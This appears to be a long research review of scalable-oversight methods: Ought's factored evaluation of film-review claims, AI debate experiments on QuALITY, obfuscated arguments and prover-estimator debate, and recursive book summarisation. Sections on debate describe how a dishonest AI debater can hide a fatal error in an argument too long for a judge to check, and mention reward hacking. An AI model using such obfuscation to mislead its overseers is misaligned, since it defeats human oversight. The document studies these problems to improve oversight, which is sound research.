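One expert claimed, in Ought's simplified wording, that "the film features a group of high-school activists". The claim is false, but the quotations "activists are rich kids angry at their parents" and "becomes a movie about slumming brats" seem to support it. The reviewer is complaining that the film falls back on a cliché about activists, and by "kids" and "brats" he means immature adults in their twenties. A judge who has only the two quotations can't know this and takes the words literally.

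Ought describes such cases with conditional probabilities. If S is the claim, q the quotations and t the full text of the review, then

P(S | q) > 0.6, but P(S | q, t) < 0.1.

A judge who calls the claim 70% likely is giving a reasonable answer to the question on the screen. This undermines the weakest-link rule, which relies on a false claim having at least one step that looks wrong to whoever judges it. Adding premises to a logical proof can never cancel a conclusion that already follows, but textual evidence can be reversed by later text, as when a sentence three paragraphs after a quotation changes what it seemed to show. Ten pages on which Clara sincerely praises Edmund make it likely that he is generous, and a judge would need to know the timing of his gifts over the whole novel to see that he probably isn't.

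The second expert was supposed to prevent this by quoting the rest of the review, but no single line settles the matter. A judge who learns that one of the activists is a college graduate, for example, might reasonably picture an adult leading a group of teenagers. Suppose the two supporting quotations make the claim 75% likely (odds of 3 to 1) and each clue against it halves the odds. After one clue the odds are 3 to 2, or 60%, and the step still passes at a threshold of 50%. It takes five clues to bring the probability below 10%. A reader of the whole review notices them all without trying, but they may not fit into 200 characters.

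The two supporting quotations are also less independent than they look, because both mislead only a reader who takes an insult literally. Someone who counts them as separate evidence will be too confident. Bowkis and colleagues see the same problem on a far larger scale in AI safety research, where ten papers might each provide evidence that a model is safe but all rely on one doubtful assumption. They argue that existing oversight methods have no satisfactory way to combine linked evidence.

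To fix this, Ought proposed letting rebuttals be claims with their own support. The second expert could then write "The activists are adults" and list the clues beneath it, so a judge would see them together. This should work when the scattered evidence can be listed, but it depends on an honest expert who has read everything and noticed which clues belong together.

Noticing that is difficult even with the whole text at hand. *WildTrace* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 AI systems on 481 questions about long documents, including little-known novels, whose writers had scattered the evidence themselves. One question asks the system to compare two episodes in which missing communication makes an innocent person look guilty. About 9% of the way into the book, an aunt burns the letters that would have explained why a young man went to sea. About 80% of the way in, a marriage certificate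 clears a woman whose marriage other people doubted. Some systems found the common theme but merged the two explanations. The best system scored 75.3% over all the questions. In Ought's trees, the experts, who had read the review, had to find such connections, and the judges only had to recognise them.

### Missing evidence and the tone of a paragraph

Ought studied the mistakes made with the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%. At this setting, the group rejected 12 true claims (false negatives) and accepted 9 false ones (false positives), though the reported precision of 0.60 fits 8 false positives better than 9. Ambiguous or figurative language, as in the claim about the activists, contributed to three of the nine false positives. Judges overlooked missing evidence in eight of the nine.

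One of these trees concerned a review of a film banned in China. The main claim was that the reviewer is glad the film's political statement reached the world despite the ban. The subclaims were that he emphasises the film's politics and its criticism of Chinese Communism, describes its politically charged reception, and is excited that it is spreading despite the ban. None of them establishes that the political statement is what pleased him, and in fact he was glad that people would see the film's artistic treatment of history. A judge has to notice that this link is missing even though every subclaim looks relevant. The second expert could see the gap but couldn't point it out, because the review contains no sentence like "I am not talking about the politics".

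Common tests of AI fact-checking may barely measure this skill. *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* (2026) classifies the reasoning in about 24,100 records of claims being checked against documents. Finding a passage and matching it to the claim was by far the most common strategy, with 27,988 instances. Noticing that evidence was absent was much rarer. A model could therefore do well on these tests and still accept the claim about China.

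True claims most often failed because the evidence for them was ambiguous or indirect. One film review describes Ruth, a patient woman who has to deal with an old racist at the nursing home where she works, watches a pickup truck spew smoke in traffic, and has the plot of her novel spoiled by a stranger in a bar. The paragraph as a whole clearly reads as praise, but no single sentence is much evidence that the film is good, and short quotations from it show only unpleasant things happening to Ruth.

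*ClueWeaver* (2026), a system for answering questions about long stories, runs into a similar difficulty. A language model judges each segment separately and keeps those with a concrete fact that bears on the question. The system can combine distant paragraphs to show that a wife didn't know about her husband's drug use. But when a character says "The cup is empty", it finds the line and can't work out what she means. The model is also instructed to discard scenery and any segment that "merely raises suspicion". That is sensible for most questions, but it could remove much of the material that conveys a reviewer's tone or an author's irony.

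Ought's judges rejected 12 claims labelled true, and mistakes by the experts who built the trees contributed substantially to 8 of those rejections. The experts wrote vague or overly specific subclaims, or left out quotations that would have convinced a judge. Some of the labels were also doubtful. Five of the rejected claims weren't clearly true, and three of the accepted claims labelled false weren't necessarily false, so the judges may have been right about some of them. A second person could have caught most of these faults before any judge saw the tree.

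Indirect evidence looks more like a limit of small trees, because even good experts can't quote a mood that no sentence states. It contributed to six of the rejected claims, but Ought lists other faults for five of them. The missing link in the tree about China is a third kind of problem, because the tree was large enough but the second expert wasn't allowed to object in words. The 49 trees therefore give only a rough idea of how often small trees would fail if everyone did their job well.

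The claims may also be easier than a random sample. Ought told its experts to choose claims that a depth-2 tree would support best, and the claims stayed close to what the reviews said. Results could be worse on questions that need more inference from the text.

### From reviews to collections of books

Ought hoped that a depth-5 tree would reliably settle many more claims than a depth-2 tree, and that the method would one day work for entire collections of books. In a 2019 talk, Ought had already described plans to give experts books that the judges hadn't read, and later all of Google. Judges would eventually spot-check complex arguments in fields they knew nothing about.

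The weakest-link rule makes deep trees hard to judge correctly, because a sound tree fails if judges reject even one of its steps. If every claim rests on three others, a depth-2 tree has four steps, but a depth-5 tree has 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121. When judges pass each sound step 90% of the time, a sound tree of 121 steps passes about three times in a million. It passes 30% of the time if they are 99% reliable on each step, and 89% of the time if they are 99.9% reliable. Ought's judges were nowhere near that reliable, so deeper trees would need far simpler steps or another way to combine the verdicts.

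Some arguments don't depend on every step. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) give the example of a claim that holds if most of the 99 papers on a subject support it. Suppose Alice says 66 of them do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 are wrong, and her opponent Bob has about a one-in-four chance of exposing her by checking one of them at random. If she says only 50 papers support the claim, one error could overturn it, and Bob may have to check all 50. Under the debate rules Li and colleagues propose, Bob can win by showing that an argument is this sensitive to small errors. They consider such sensitivity suspicious in any argument that relies on fuzzy human judgment at each step. Every tree that the weakest-link rule accepts has this sensitivity. However, a majority rule wouldn't have helped the judges with the claim about China,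 because the subclaims could all be true and the conclusion still didn't follow from them.

*ART* (2026), a method for language models, drops the weakest-link rule in another way. A claim has supporting and attacking arguments beneath it, and a judge model compares these in pairs to work out how strong the claim is. Because the attacks are arguments rather than bare quotations, one of them could be that a link is missing.

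Ought never tried the deeper trees. It ended its factored evaluation experiments at the end of 2019 and built Elicit, which began as a tool for forecasters. Ought later described Elicit as a research assistant that finds and summarises academic papers. Nobody seems to have repeated the film-review experiment with human judges.

The closest successor, Elicit's *Factored Verification* (George and Stuhlmüller, 2023), had a language model split a summary into separate claims, check each one against the source, and multiply the resulting probabilities. A summary with four claims at 90% each scores 66%, whereas a weakest-link rule, which takes the lowest probability, would give it 90%. ChatGPT could answer only yes or no for each claim, so both rules gave the same score for that model.

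On 4,000 test items, ChatGPT distinguished faithful summaries from subtly false ones 71.2% of the time when it checked the claims separately, compared with 63.3% when it listed and checked them all at once. GPT-4 scored 76.2% when it checked claims separately and 75.5% when it reasoned step by step without splitting them up, a difference that could be due to chance. Splitting helped the weaker model more, which may remain informative even though both models are long out of date. But the models had the relevant source text for every check, and Ought's judges never did. The method divides up the claims but not the reading, so it avoids the problem with the activists without solving it.

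George and Stuhlmüller had also tried using contractors who weren't experts in the subject to check claims. The contractors agreed with one another only 38% of the time on claims that the source didn't support.

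## Judges who have not read the story and debaters who have

In Ought's film-review experiment, an expert who wanted to attack an argument could only quote the review. In a debate, each side can also explain what is wrong with the other's case, and one judge follows the whole exchange. Most experiments with this kind of debate use QuALITY (Question Answering with Long Input Texts, Yes!), a set of multiple-choice questions about texts of around 5,000 words, many of them science-fiction stories. Researchers keep two of the four answers to each question, the correct one and a tempting wrong one. Two debaters read the story, and each argues for one answer. In the strictest version, the judge must choose using only the debaters' arguments and the passages they quote.

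The experiments mostly use hard questions. Most people got these wrong when they had 45 seconds with the story, but everyone got them right with unlimited time. A judge who can't read the story is therefore unlikely to guess the answer, and careful readers agree on it.

### A dispute about an alien ship

In one of the stories, an alien ship is carrying off a group of people, and the question asks for the ship's main concern. Suppose Alice argues that the ship wants to deliver its passengers unharmed to its masters, while Bob argues that it wants to deliver them unharmed to the bounty hunters who are after them. The answers differ only in who will receive the passengers, so the judge can ignore the rest of the plot.

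Bob quotes the ship's warning that its masters will be displeased if the passengers arrive damaged, and says this is typical of bounty hunters. Alice replies that the story never mentions bounty hunters, a kind of reply that Ought's second expert had no way to make. No quotation can prove her claim, because it is about all 5,000 words, but a single quotation could disprove it. Bob has read the story and wants to win, so if he doesn't produce one, the judge has good reason to believe Alice.

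The same approach could work for Clara's novel. One debater says that Edmund's gifts always come shortly before he asks her for money, and challenges the other to name a gift that didn't. The judge can see whether the other debater has an answer without reading 300 pages. But this works only if the other debater can find a passage that disproves the claim, when there is one, and the judge can see why it matters.

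### The experiments on QuALITY

For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 experienced writers to argue for right and wrong answers. Each argument had up to 500 characters and came with one to three passages from the story. The judges were 194 Mechanical Turk workers, who had 90 seconds per question and could look through the story as they answered. They were given the story alone, the story and the passages, or the story, the passages and the arguments. The passages helped, but adding the arguments did not help further. In a follow-up survey, about a quarter of the workers said they had come to ignore the arguments because they found them misleading.

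The writers had argued without seeing each other's work, so perhaps the judges needed to see replies. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues tested this in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) by paying ten writers to produce counter-arguments to the existing arguments. The 16 judges were the better-performing half of a trial group and had up to five minutes for each judgment. They did slightly worse with arguments and counter-arguments than without them, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

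Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, kept the story from the judges. Most of their 19 participants belonged to New York University's debate team. In each turn, a debater could write 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotations, which the software marked as genuine. The judge could question both debaters and decided when to stop. For comparison, other judges took part in what the researchers called consultancy, in which they questioned a single adviser who had to argue for the wrong answer half the time.

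Judges were right in 84% of the 154 debates and 74% of the 96 consultancies. In an average debate, they saw only 3.5% of the story, or about 970 characters. They were often too sure of themselves, however. A judge who gave probability *p* to the correct answer after asking for *t* further rounds scored

log₂ *p* − 0.05*t*.

Before the penalty for extra rounds, a judge who put 95% on an answer lost 0.07 points if it was correct and 4.3 if it was wrong. Answering 50% at the start meant losing one point. The average loss in debates was 0.89, so although the judges were right 84% of the time, they scored only slightly better than someone who answered 50% every time. When they were at least 95% confident, they were right only 88% of the time.

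When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate had no advantage over consultancy. GPT-4 quoted 127 characters of new text per round, compared with the human debaters' 362, and kept repeating passages it had already used.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got better debates from a later version of the model. It wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a model picked the most persuasive one. Debates lasted three rounds, with at most 150 words per argument. The researchers recruited 30 human judges, kept 21 after training and testing, and gave them 47 questions in the final phase. These judges did much better with debates than with a single adviser or no help.

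| Experiment | Judges | Accuracy with debate | Accuracy in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | People with 90 seconds to look at the story | 71.7% | 73.3% with passages only; 68.0% with neither |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | People with 5 minutes to look at the story | 72.2% | 74.8% with passages only |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | People without the story | 84% | 74% with one adviser |
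| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 debaters | People without the story | 78% | 80% with one adviser |
| Khan and colleagues, human judges | People without the story | 88% | 78% with one adviser; 60% with no help |
| Khan and colleagues, model judges | GPT-4-Turbo without the story | 76% | 54% with one adviser; 48% with no help |

(The figures in the top row are for questions whose wrong answer tempted both hurried and careful readers, about half of the total.)

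Khan and colleagues also found that more persuasive debaters made the model judge more accurate, while more persuasive lone advisers made it less accurate. This matters because training models to win debates trains them to persuade. If persuasion helped liars as much as honest debaters, that training would not make judges more accurate.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, found the same trend, but weaker. They used only models, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debaters, and tried nine kinds of question. Three of these relied on an article that the judge couldn't see. On those questions, every judge model except the weakest did better with a debate than with neither the debate nor the article, and every judge did better still when it could read the article.

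On the tasks with no hidden article, debate gave the weaker judges little or no advantage over answering alone. Kenton and colleagues examined 12 debates about logic puzzles in which their strongest judge chose the wrong answer. In 11 of them, the judge itself made a logical error, often after the honest debater had pointed out the flaw.

### Why the early experiments found no benefit

The early and later results differ mostly because the studies compared debate with different things. Parrish and colleagues compared it with giving judges carefully chosen passages. The later studies compared it with a single adviser who was wrong half the time, or with no help at all. The first study would also have looked mildly positive if compared with no help, because passages and arguments together raised accuracy from 68.0% to 71.7%.

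Khan and colleagues' model judge showed the same pattern. It did best with quotations alone, worse with quotations and arguments together, and worst with arguments alone. In both cases, most of the benefit seems to come from having someone who has read the story choose the right passages. Ought's judges may have benefited for the same reason. But a judge can't learn from quotations alone that the story never mentions bounty hunters.

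Longer exchanges probably didn't make the difference. Khan and colleagues' model judges did best after one or two rounds, and Kenton and colleagues found that three rounds were no better than one. Letting human judges ask the debaters questions didn't help either. However, a quarter of the mistakes in Michael and colleagues' debates came from judges who stopped after one round, before anyone could answer a false claim, which is some evidence that longer exchanges help.

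All four studies guaranteed that quotations were real, so the guarantee can't explain the difference either. The positive results do depend on it, however. Without it, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story in which that answer is right, and the judge couldn't tell.

The single adviser is a weak baseline for debate. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that debate's advantage in these studies was over advisers who had to defend the wrong answer half the time. A judge who always believes such an adviser scores 50%, and GPT-4-Turbo's 54% was barely better. Real advisers usually get to say what they think. When Kenton and colleagues let the adviser choose which answer to defend, it picked the correct one 88% of the time on the questions with hidden articles, and judges were more accurate with it than with a debate in which one side had chosen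 its answer. But judges tended to believe the adviser even when it was wrong, whereas in debates they caught more of the wrong answers and rejected more of the right ones.

Whether consultancy or debate is better depends on how reliable the adviser is. Suppose, using invented figures, that judges in a consultancy accept 95% of the adviser's correct answers and catch 20% of the wrong ones, while judges in a debate accept 85% and catch 60%. If the adviser is right 88% of the time, judges reach an accuracy of 86% with consultancy and 82% with debate. If the adviser is right only 60% of the time, they reach 65% with consultancy and 75% with debate. The two methods are equally accurate when the adviser is right 80% of the time. Debate is therefore more useful when the adviser is often wrong, and it may also be useful when the adviser is rarely wrong but those few errors would be very harmful.

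Some of the benefit of a debate comes from hearing both sides, even if neither side answers the other. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) tested this on hard questions. The judge was right 56.7% of the time with one adviser, 62.0% with two who argued separately for opposite answers, and 65.7% with a debate. So more than half of the debate's gain over one adviser came from adding a second adviser.

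### Studies from 2025 and 2026

GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro are now several generations old, so their exact scores are weak evidence about current models. Researchers have also largely moved on to other tasks. One reason, given in Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), is that hiding a text leaves the judge's reasoning ability intact, whereas people supervising a very capable AI system might lack skills as well as facts.

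*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025), which also used QuALITY, selected debating strategies by how often they persuaded a judge who saw only the transcript. It reports that this improved generalisation, which fits Khan and colleagues' finding that persuasion and truth can go together.

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), pairs of models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 advised weaker judges. In 10 of 12 comparisons, the judges were more accurate when the models worked together to resolve their disagreements than when they debated. This gives some reason to doubt that competition between the models is the main source of debate's benefits.

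Debate may still be useful for training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) trained a strong model on the verdicts of a weaker model that was kept fixed. Debate reduced reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task properly.

Newer studies with human judges have mixed results. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) recruited people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19, who judged claims more accurately after a debate than after hearing one adviser. When the single adviser disagreed with judges who held mainstream views, the judges' accuracy fell from 65.5% to 52.6%. QuALITY can't be used to test the effect of prior views, because nobody starts with a strong opinion about a story they haven't read.

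*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) measured what judges knew about a topic before the debate and found that only the human judges corrected themselves. If that holds elsewhere, experiments with model judges may underestimate what debate can do for people. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) had each participant judge one debate, in a study planned for 400 people. Some debates contained features meant to sway the judge unfairly, such as jargon or length, and the researchers concluded that cognitive biases compromise debate as a safety method.

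Nobody seems to have repeated the experiments with human judges and hidden stories using models from 2025 or 2026 as debaters. Anyone who uses newer models as judges will have to check whether those models have memorized the stories, many of which are freely available online. Khan and colleagues' model judge, which scored 48% without help, apparently couldn't use any such memory.

### A flaw that neither debater can find

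In a debate about a short story, an honest debater can usually find the mistake in an opponent's argument by rereading. Barnes and Christiano found harder cases when they tested debate with people. Even after they fixed several problems in the rules, a dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. In *Debate update* (2020), they called this the problem of obfuscated arguments. They had no solution, and thought the problem might limit iterated amplification as well as debate.

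Testing whether a number is prime gives a simple example. Suppose N is a 600-digit product of two secret 300-digit primes, and Alice claims that N is prime. If she were right, no number from 2 up to √N, which is about 10³⁰⁰, would divide it. She splits these possible factors into 1,000 ranges and claims that each one contains no factor of N. Exactly one of these 1,000 claims is false, but neither she nor Bob knows which, because no practical method can find the factors of such a number.

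Bob has to challenge one range. If he guesses, he has a 1 in 1,000 chance of choosing the false claim. Alice then splits that range into 1,000 smaller ones, and he has to guess again. Getting down to a single number takes about 100 rounds, so his chance of guessing right every time is about 1 in 10³⁰⁰. After one wrong guess, every claim he challenges is true, and the judge sees Alice win. But when the debaters were counting primes below a million, Bob could count them himself, so he always knew which half was wrong.

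Even if the judge could check ten whole ranges at random, the chance of finding the false claim would be only 1%. The conclusion is false even though each claim, taken alone, is 99.9% likely to be true.

The judge can't solve this by siding with Bob whenever he says there must be a mistake somewhere, because if N really were prime, Alice would make the same 1,000 claims and Bob could raise the same objection. The judge must either accept some false arguments or reject some true ones.

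Bob could explain to the judge a fast test that shows N isn't prime without finding a factor. The problem remains for questions where he has no such alternative. An AI system might have learned in training to recognise a wrong answer without being able to give reasons that a person could follow.

The debaters also cannot always write out the whole argument in steps small enough for a person to follow. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a short argument between AI systems may become impossibly long in that form. For example, if the number of human-sized steps grows as the cube of the number of AI-sized steps, an argument with 10,000 steps for an AI has a trillion for a person. The judge can then follow only one path through the argument, which someone has to choose.

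### Estimates instead of a search

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) gives Bob an easier job. Alice, the prover, still splits the question into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, states how likely each claim is to be true and doesn't have to find the false one. Alice then picks one of his estimates and says whether it is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that claim until they reach one that the judge can settle directly. Rewards in each round give Bob a reason to make estimates that Alice can't correct.

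In the example, Bob gives each of the 1,000 ranges a 99.9% chance of containing no factor. Alice can't show that one of these estimates is badly wrong, because she doesn't know where the factor is either. The protocol relies on neither of them knowing which claim is false. Alice can't take advantage of Bob's ignorance if nobody with her computing power can tell the false claim from the true ones. In the paper's simplified account, if she splits a claim and hides the flaw again, Bob's estimate is off by at most 1/q², where q is the number of claims in each split, or one in a million when q is 1,000.

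Small doubts about the steps of an argument can add up to serious doubt about its conclusion. If Bob gave each of the 1,000 ranges an independent 99.9% chance of containing no factor, the chance that none contained one would be 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Alice's argument would then give the judge little reason to believe that N is prime, even though nobody has found the mistake.

The same thing can happen when N is prime. Bob may still put 99.9% on each range, and Alice can object only that each estimate is 0.1 percentage points too low, so she would lose even though her argument is true. The protocol therefore assumes that an honest prover has a *stable* argument, one whose conclusion hardly changes when the probabilities of its parts change slightly. The claim that most of 99 papers agree is stable when 66 of them do, because lowering each paper's probability by 0.1 percentage points reduces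 the expected number of supporting papers by less than 0.1. An argument that rules out every factor of N is unstable because a single factor would change the answer.

Under this assumption, the paper proves that the honest debater can win with about as much computing power as the opponent uses. It doesn't prove that the questions people care about have stable arguments, and some may have only unstable ones. The proof shows that good strategies exist, but training may not find them. The judge also still has to judge the small claim at the end correctly, which may be hard, since Ought's judges disagreed widely about steps only a few lines long.

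### From short stories to novels

In every experiment on QuALITY, the debaters had access to the whole story, so no experiment tested a group in which nobody had read it. The experiments are evidence that people can check an answer without reading the story, provided that two well-informed opponents disagree about the answer.

The judges also had help that readers of Clara's novel wouldn't get, because someone who knew the story had written the question and both answers. If one of the answers is "Edmund gives presents when he wants money", the judge doesn't have to think of that possibility, but the thirty workers would have had to.

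A 300-page novel is roughly 18 times as long as a 5,000-word text. For some questions, the extra length wouldn't matter to the judge. If the reason Clara won't sell the house lies in the tin box and the buyer's pond, two quotations are enough in a book of any size. A pattern may need many more. Showing that a dozen of Edmund's gifts each came before a request for money takes 24 quotations, one for each gift and one for each request. At 100 characters each, they would fill ten turns under the limit set by Michael and colleagues, whose debates lasted 2.7 rounds on average. Challenging the opponent to name an exception would be quicker, but the judge would have to trust the opponent to find one if it existed.

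QuALITY also provides little evidence about questions on which careful readers disagree, because the researchers tried to leave such questions out. Even so, Michael and colleagues' debaters rated the official answer as completely arguable about 10% of the time. Questions about irony or a character's motives would probably be arguable more often.

Obfuscated arguments seem less of a danger for novels than for long technical arguments, as long as the debaters have read the book. The explanation involving the tin box is unstable because it fails if someone has misread one page, but an honest debater who knows the book can turn to that page. If a library is too large for either debater to read, the honest one might also have to rely on other people's reports, and could suspect that one was wrong without knowing which.

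## Summarising whole books from summaries of their parts

Before most of the debate experiments, OpenAI tried a harder task, in which no worker reads the whole text. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), including Christiano, trained GPT-3 to summarise entire novels, although the model could take in only about 1,500 words at a time. They present the work as a version of iterated amplification in which a program always splits the task the same way.

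### A book in two hundred passages

The program first cuts a book into passages of about 600 tokens, or 450 words, since a token is roughly three-quarters of a word. A typical book has about 200 such passages. The model summarises each in at most 128 tokens. The program then joins neighbouring summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and the same model summarises each group in at most 192 tokens, which leaves about 20 summaries. Another round reduces them to about three, and a last round produces one summary of at most 384 tokens. A 300-page novel has about 120,000 tokens, so the final summary is at most roughly 1/300 of its length.

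A passage from the middle of a novel may make little sense alone, so the model also receives as many earlier summaries from the same level as will fit in its input. At the bottom level, that is about ten full-length summaries, which cover roughly 15 pages of the book.

People trained GPT-3 one step at a time. For some steps they wrote a summary for it to imitate. For others they chose the better of two summaries it had written, and a second model learned to predict their choices. Further training then adjusted GPT-3 to write summaries that the second model scored highly.

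Nobody had to read a whole book, because graders compared a summary only with the text the model had just received, either a passage or a dozen lower-level summaries. Reading a passage took about two and a half minutes and summarising it took four, while reading a whole book took more than 12 hours and summarising it took at least another hour. Wu and colleagues estimated that the time needed for 100,000 small judgments and examples would have been enough to produce summaries of at most 2,000 whole books.

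The weakness of this arrangement is that a grader can't see mistakes made at lower levels. If a summary of chapter 3 wrongly says that Edmund is a doctor, the grader one level up will approve a summary that repeats the mistake.

### Ratings from people who had read the books

To grade the final summaries, Wu and colleagues chose 40 of the most popular books of 2020, which the model had not seen in training. Two people read each book, each wrote a summary, and then they rated the models' summaries and each other's from 1 to 7.

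More than 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, and more than 15% scored 5. People's summaries sometimes got these scores too, so the paper claims that the model matched human quality for about 5% of books. With three summaries for each of 40 books, 5% is only about six summaries. On average, the model's summaries were much worse than people's.

The whole-book summaries also got lower ratings than the summaries at any single step, as one would expect if mistakes add up from level to level. Training on the upper levels didn't fix this. A model trained only on the first dozen or so passages of each book, and on the summary that combines them, did about as well as one trained on the whole tree. Wu and colleagues couldn't fully explain why the extra training made so little difference. One possible reason is that graders agreed less often when the summaries they had to work from were confusing.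 The result is discouraging for iterated amplification, which relies on each new level of training to improve the model, though the cause may be how this model was trained.

The readers complained most often that the model confused characters and credited them with one another's actions. Many summaries read like lists of events, and one summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency. In *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand for a dance, and the model reported a marriage proposal. The rest of the chapter makes the meaning clear, so this mistake comes directly from the context limit. The other faults might have appeared even if GPT-3 could have read the whole book at once.

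### Answering questions from a summary

Wu and colleagues also used two existing tests. One, *BookSum* (2021), is a collection of summaries of paragraphs, chapters and whole books. The best GPT-3 model scored 43.2 on a measure of how many words a summary shares with the reference summary, compared with 39.5 for the best earlier system without access to the reference. Shared words are a crude sign of quality, and GPT-3's training data may have included some of these books.

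*The NarrativeQA Reading Comprehension Challenge* (Kočiský, Schwarz and colleagues, 2017) contains questions about books and film scripts that were meant to require an understanding of the whole story. To answer them, Wu and colleagues gave their summaries to a separate model that never saw the original text. The model scored 18.5 for overlap with the correct answers when it had only the final summary, and 21.0 when it had the longer set of summaries from one level down, so the last round of summarising had removed some of the answers. An earlier system that searched the full text for relevant passages scored 32.0.

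These questions are probably easier to answer from a summary than most questions about a book. *A Study of the Tasks and Models in Machine Reading Comprehension* (2020) explains that the people who wrote them had read Wikipedia's plot summaries and not the books. They could ask only about things that someone had chosen to put in a summary.

Models' memory of books from training was a bigger problem. The largest GPT-3 model, given no summary, beat every earlier system on three of the four measures, so it must have known many of the stories from training. Renaming the characters doesn't reliably prevent this. When Wu and colleagues gave the model a version of *Harry Potter* with many characters renamed, it still replaced "you-know-who" with "Voldemort".

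### How the tin box disappears

Suppose the thirty workers now have to summarise Clara's novel, with no particular question in mind. The worker with chunk 4 reads ten pages about a wedding, a quarrel over money and a letter, and two sentences saying that Clara's brother buries a tin box under the pear tree. She writes a hundred words about the wedding, the quarrel and the letter, and leaves out the box.

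The summariser who leaves out the box has done her job well, because OpenAI's instructions told graders to penalise small details that didn't matter, and the box doesn't matter in these ten pages. A grader who saw only those pages would approve her summary, and training would then make later summaries more likely to leave out such details.

The worker who merges chunks 1 to 10 can't include the box, because none of the ten summaries mentions it. The worker with chunk 28 reads that Clara refuses to sell the house and that the buyer wants to dig a pond. He also has some earlier summaries for background, but the box isn't in those either. So the final summary says that Clara refuses to sell, but gives no reason or a wrong one. Someone would have to reread chunk 4 to learn about the box, and the procedure never returns to the text.

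Wu and colleagues gave mystery novels as an example of this problem. They also described a harder case, in which many small details build up to love or resentment but each is too minor for a chapter summary. Edmund's gifts are details of this kind. Wu and colleagues thought a model that learned how to split a book, instead of following a fixed rule, might avoid some of these losses, but probably not all.

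Workers who know the question in advance can keep details they would otherwise drop as minor. If the question is "What did Clara's brother bury?", the worker with chunk 4 will report the box, and everyone above her will know to pass it on. Suppose a detail like this has a 30% chance of surviving each of three rounds of summarising when nobody knows the question, and a 90% chance when everybody does. Telling the workers the question then raises its chance of reaching the final summary from about 3% to 73%.

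Wu and colleagues took 100 NarrativeQA questions and, at every step, told the model to answer the question or else to summarise whatever was relevant to it. By their own grading, the final text contained correct answers to 29 of the questions, compared with 10 for ordinary summaries.

The drawback is that the group has to read the book again for each question. One tree takes about 224 summaries: 200 at the bottom, 20 above them, then 3, and 1 at the top. NarrativeQA has about 30 questions per text, so answering them all this way would take about 6,720 summaries. An ordinary tree can be reused, so the same 30 questions would take about 224 summaries and 30 short answers.

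Even a worker who knows the question may miss the connection, as the worker with chunk 4 did when asked why Clara won't sell the house. Some later systems therefore return to the text with a better question after gathering more information.

### One running summary instead of a tree

A group could instead read the book in order and keep a single summary, which each worker updates and shortens when it gets too long. The worker with chunk 28 will see the box and the pond together if the box is still in the summary by then. But the box has to survive 23 updates to get that far, and if it has a 95% chance of surviving each one, it has a 31% chance of surviving them all.

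*BooookScore* (Chang, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared the two methods on 100 recently published books. Four experienced proofreaders read GPT-4's summaries without the books, marked anything confusing and wrote down the question it raised, such as "Who is this mysterious man?" They marked 840 problems in the running summaries, about 22 per 100 sentences, and 353 in those made by merging, about 13 per 100. The proofreaders later checked one another's marks and agreed with about 80% of them.

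The most common problem with both methods was that summaries mentioned a person or thing without explaining who or what it was. Running summaries did this about twice as often as merged ones, and they left out an event's cause more than twice as often. Merging was slightly worse only for contradictions, such as a mother appearing to marry her own son.

Chang and colleagues then had GPT-4 look for the same kinds of problem in summaries by other models. The score is the percentage of sentences in which GPT-4 found none.

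| Model | Chunk size in tokens | Merged summaries | Running summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2,048 | 89.1 | 82.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2,048 | 84.2 | 67.0 |
| Mixtral | 2,048 | 81.5 | 64.5 |
| Claude 2 | 2,048 | 91.1 | 78.6 |
| Claude 2 | 88,000 | 90.3 | 90.9 |

Claude 2's results suggest that frequent rewriting causes much of the loss of clarity in running summaries. The books averaged 190,000 tokens, or 93 small chunks but only three large ones. With three chunks, the model updated its summary only twice, and the running summary was as clear as the merged one.

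The proofreaders preferred the clearer, merged summary overall in 54% of comparisons and the running summary in 44%, though they thought the running summary had the better level of detail in 83%. Nobody compared the summaries with the books, so neither the score nor these preferences show whether a summary is true.

### Claims checked by people who had read the book

Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) made that comparison in *FABLES*. They hired 14 people who had already read recent novels for pleasure, so they didn't have to pay anyone to read them. Five models summarised 26 of these books by merging, and GPT-4 split the summaries into 3,158 claims. The readers judged every claim with the text of the book at hand, and quoted evidence where they could. Each book took them about 11 hours.

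| Model | Chunk size in tokens | Faithful | Partly supported | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 180,000 | 90.9% | 6.7% | 2.1% |
| GPT-4 | 2,048 | 78.2% | 16.0% | 4.6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100,000 | 77.6% | 12.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2,048 | 71.5% | 13.1% | 11.3% |
| Mixtral | 2,048 | 68.7% | 17.2% | 11.5% |

(The readers couldn't verify the remaining claims.)

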